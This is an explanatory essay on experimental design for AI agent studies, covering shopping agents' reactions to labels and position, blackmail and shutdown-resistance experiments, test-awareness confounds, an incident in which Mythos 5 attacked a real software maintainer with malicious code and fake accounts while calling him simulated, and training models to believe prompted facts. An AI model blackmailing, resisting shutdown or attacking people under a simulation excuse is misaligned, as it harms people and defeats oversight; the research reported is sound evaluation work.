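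| Change to a product with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Position also affected the agents' choices. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to choose it, while moving it to the top left corner gave only half that increase. Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced this effect.

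The estimate for "Sponsored" is the effect of the label at a fixed position. As Allouah and colleagues point out, a seller who pays for an advert in a real shop usually gets a better position as well, so the total effect of advertising could be positive even though the label alone makes agents less likely to choose the product.

They also had a language model rewrite one product's description, and ran 200 trials with each version, using the same shuffles for both. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the shopping model. In 75 per cent of the combinations of product category and model, the change wasn't significant. The rewriting may still have had an effect there, because by the formula above, 200 trials per version can reliably detect a change from 50 per cent only if it is about 14 points or more. Reusing the same shuffles may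 make smaller changes detectable.

In a poster on the same project, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues report results for newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. The agents still avoided sponsored products and favoured the ones the platform endorsed, and the effect of position still differed between models. The poster gives no effect sizes, so we can't tell whether the newer models react less strongly than the older ones.

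### Editing the page before the agent reads it

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes ABxLab, software that intercepts a web page and changes it before the agent sees it. The agent has two product pages open in separate tabs and up to ten actions to add one product to the cart. The main experiment combined 50 pairs of products, ten short sales messages such as "This product is a best seller!", and three conditions (no message, a message on one product, and a message on the other). Including further experiments, they ran 17 models more than 80,000 times in total.

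The table gives the effect of a message in percentage points, averaged over the ten messages.

| | Original pairs | Equal ratings | Equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.5 | −2.0 | 0.0 |

The messages didn't affect GPT-4.1 Nano's choices because it nearly always took the product it viewed first. For GPT-5, making the prices equal raised the effect of the same messages on the same product pairs from 21.7 to 53.3 points. The effect of a sales message on GPT-5 therefore has no single value, even when the wording is fixed.

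The effects of ratings in this study are less secure than those of messages. In the original pairs, o4 Mini favoured the higher-rated product by 81.2 points, but Cherep and colleagues used the products' existing ratings, and a product that customers like may also have a better description. The study has a good check for price. When the software set both prices in a pair to the same value, no model significantly preferred the product that had been cheaper, which suggests that the agents had reacted to the price itself. ACES changes ratings at random, and its results suggest that agents react to ratings as well.

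Thirty people also made 50 choices each between the original pairs. The effects on their choices ranged from 4 to 10 points, and only the effect of the messages was significant. Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are often 3 to 10 times as susceptible as people. Agents do seem more susceptible, but the multiple is imprecise because three of the four human effects could be zero.

A later experiment, *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), found that agents chose the first option in 56.3 per cent of 14,976 trials. It balanced the order of the options, so this preference doesn't bias its estimates of other effects. It also measured how large a price difference would cancel the advantage of being first. At equal prices, every model chose the first option nearly every time, but on the models that responded to price, a difference of at most 3.2 per cent cancelled that advantage. The difference needed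 was 14.0 per cent on GPT-4o mini and more than 80 per cent on two models that hardly responded to price. A very weak preference can therefore change choice rates by almost 50 points if the options are otherwise the same.

### Threats of replacement and requests to shut down

The same design can test why an agent does something harmful. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) introduced the email-assistant blackmail scenario that Macar and colleagues later adapted. Lynch and colleagues varied the goal in the assistant's instructions and whether the company planned to replace the assistant. In some of the 16 models they tested, either a goal conflict or a threat of replacement could be enough to produce harmful behaviour.

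Crossing the two factors can show whether the effect of the threat depends on the goal, so a researcher should report the blackmail rate for each combination instead of one average. But each factor changes more than one thing at once. For example, an email announcing that the company will wipe the assistant at 5 pm adds a deadline as well as a threat. An email saying that the company will wipe some other system at 5 pm would keep the deadline and remove the threat.

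Shutdown experiments have gone further in separating explanations. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a study by Schlatter and colleagues (2026) in which 13 models solved a series of maths problems. Partway through, the model received a warning that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut it down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 still managed to answer later problems in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

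The models may have resisted shutdown to protect themselves, or they may have prioritised finishing the problems. When Schlatter and colleagues added an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was 67 per cent when it was told to comply even if this interfered with its task, and 2 per cent when it was told that the instruction took priority over any other.

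These results fit the idea that the original instructions were ambiguous, but they don't rule out self-preservation. A model could want to keep running and still obey a sufficiently firm order. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, ran a test that better separates the two explanations. According to Thorstad, three leading models stopped resisting entirely when the instructions explained that they could comply by asking for the next problem. They also stopped when the instructions said that a more capable system would replace them. If self-preservation had caused the resistance, announcing a permanent replacement should have increased it.

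This is fairly strong evidence against self-preservation in that task, though the announcement also gave the models a reason to cooperate. A cleaner comparison would keep the ambiguous instructions, give a reason in both versions, and vary only whether the model returns after an hour or never returns. The clear instructions would work less well because resistance under them is near zero, which makes a difference hard to detect.

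An edit can change a run's score without changing the model's decision. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran two scenarios from Lynch and colleagues with and without an instruction to narrate the ethical reasoning at length. In the blackmail scenario, the narration changed the score of some runs from "refuse" to "hedge", but in all of those runs the model was refusing the blackmail when it hit the length limit. The paper recommends harder and less public scenarios, since newer models may have learned about the published ones.

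### When an edit suggests a test

An edit can also change whether the model believes the situation is real. Suppose, for example, that a model suspects a test in 20 per cent of runs without a threat and 60 per cent of runs with one.

| | Blackmail without threat | Blackmail with threat |
|---|---|---|
| Does not suspect a test | 10% | 50% |
| Suspects a test | 2% | 5% |

The overall rates are 8.4 per cent without the threat and 23 per cent with it, an effect of about 15 points. If the threat hadn't raised suspicion, the rate with it would have been 41 per cent, an effect of about 33 points. Random assignment doesn't correct for the suspicion, because the threat itself causes it. The 15 points are a valid estimate of how the threat affects behaviour in this simulation, but a poor guide to its effect in a company where nothing looks staged.

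Looking only at runs in which the model doesn't mention a test doesn't solve the problem either. Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of runs where it said the scenario was real and 6.5 per cent of runs where it said it was being tested. But the researchers didn't assign those statements, so the model's inclinations may have influenced them. The model may look harder for signs of a test when it is already inclined to refuse, and may skip the question when it is inclined to blackmail.

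*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports two measures of whether a model suspects it is being tested. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute count how often the model mentions being tested without a prompt to do so, and separately ask it to distinguish test transcripts from records of the institute's own use of Claude Code, a programming agent. The unprompted count misses suspicion that the model doesn't write down. The prompted test measures what the model can work out when asked, which may be more than it considers during a run. Participants in *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) rated its test scenarios an average of 4.10 out of 5 for realism, but human ratings can't replace either measure because a model may notice regularities that people miss.

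A better experiment would change the suspicion directly. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) came close to this after a real incident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test at the institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had no connection to the test, and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. Its reasoning described the people it targeted as simulated.

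The researchers inserted up to 16 randomly chosen pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person and that the internet was real into a summary of the run from just before the attack.

1. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another program inventing the tool results so that no action reached the internet.
2. They asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person and was within the scope of the test.

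With about four of the 16 additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16 it continued the attack in every run. When the summary also included a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of about 4 to 30 per cent. Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that real people would be harmed.

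So the additions changed what the models said about the situation much more than they changed what Mythos 5 did in it. One interpretation is that the supposed simulation was an excuse for the attack rather than the reason for it. Järviniemi and colleagues favour a similar interpretation, which they call motivated reasoning. But a model's answer to a direct question may differ from what it assumes during a long task, and the invented tool results may have weakened the effect of some of the edits by looking artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often.

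Suspecting a test can also make a model either less or more likely to attack. They think that Opus 5.5 may have attacked less than earlier Anthropic models partly because it more often wrote that someone might be testing its alignment. But a model that thinks its targets are simulated may be more willing to attack them. Researchers should therefore record what kind of test the model suspects, not only whether it suspects one.

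In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) are trying to train models to believe invented facts placed in the prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of such facts. Before each document, a marked part of the prompt stated the fact, so that the model would learn to treat any new fact placed there as something it already knew. With 10,000 training facts, the share of answers that relied on a new fact without citing the prompt rose from 9 to 86 per cent on simple questions. The belief was weaker when a user challenged it.

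If this method worked on larger models, a researcher could keep the scenario the same and give the same model either "this is a real deployment" or an unrelated fact. Preliminary alignment tests showed no benefit, because the small model often acted as though it believed ordinary prompts. The method is therefore untested on the models for which suspicion is a serious problem.

### Agents that share an environment

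The difference in outcomes between two versions of the environment is the effect of switching all runs from one version to the other only if the runs don't affect each other. This assumption is called no interference, and it fails easily when agents share a website.

Suppose 200 agents compete for 100 clinic appointments, and a new version of the instructions only makes an agent quicker. If half the agents get the new version, they might take 70 appointments and leave 30 for the others. The booking rates are then 70 and 30 per cent, so the new instructions appear to add 40 percentage points. But if all 200 agents get the new version, there are still only 100 appointments, and the booking rate stays at 50 per cent.

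Interference can also hide an effect. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), agents buy products in a simulated market and then rate the sellers for other buyers. If a researcher showed a persuasive message to half of the buyers, those buyers' ratings could change what the other half bought, which would shrink the difference between the halves.

If the question is about a single agent, giving each run its own copy of the environment prevents runs from affecting each other. ABxLab comes close to this, since a run ends when the agent puts a product in the cart, before any purchase can change the stock or the reviews. If the question is what happens when everyone adopts a new version, the researcher should assign entire markets to one version or the other. Each market then counts as one observation, so 20 markets with 50 buyers each provide 20 observations, not 1,000.

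### From the simulation to deployment

A valid estimate for a simulated shop is an estimate for that shop. To apply it elsewhere, a researcher has to know which features of the situation change the effect and how common they are in the new setting. If s stands for the type of situation, then

effect in deployment = Σ (effect in s) × (share of s in deployment)

In ABxLab, a message shifts GPT-5's choices by 53.3 points when ratings and prices are equal and by 21.7 points when only ratings are equal. If a tenth of real choices were of the first kind and the rest of the second, the average effect would be about 25 points. This average is valid only if the experiment covered every type of situation that matters, and Cherep and colleagues warn that choosing between two products with short text messages is far simpler than real shopping.

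Some researchers skip this step. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates a market of AI shoppers in which a good position is worth 1.30 units, while differences in quality and price are worth about 0.15. Of the 1.30, 0.90 comes from ACES and 0.40 comes from a study of a different task, which measured how accurately language models use information at different places in their input. Adding the two may count one bias twice. The paper describes the dominance of position as a modelling assumption tied to current models. For the price-sensitive models in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, a price difference of about 3 per cent would have outweighed position.

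For ordinary behaviour, a company can avoid the problem by randomising in deployment. For example, a shop can show half of its visiting agents one layout and half another. It would be wrong to run such experiments on blackmail or attacks on a stranger's software, so evidence about those has to come from simulations and unplanned incidents. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model has said it is in a simulation. The incident they report is a good argument for this, because Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them.
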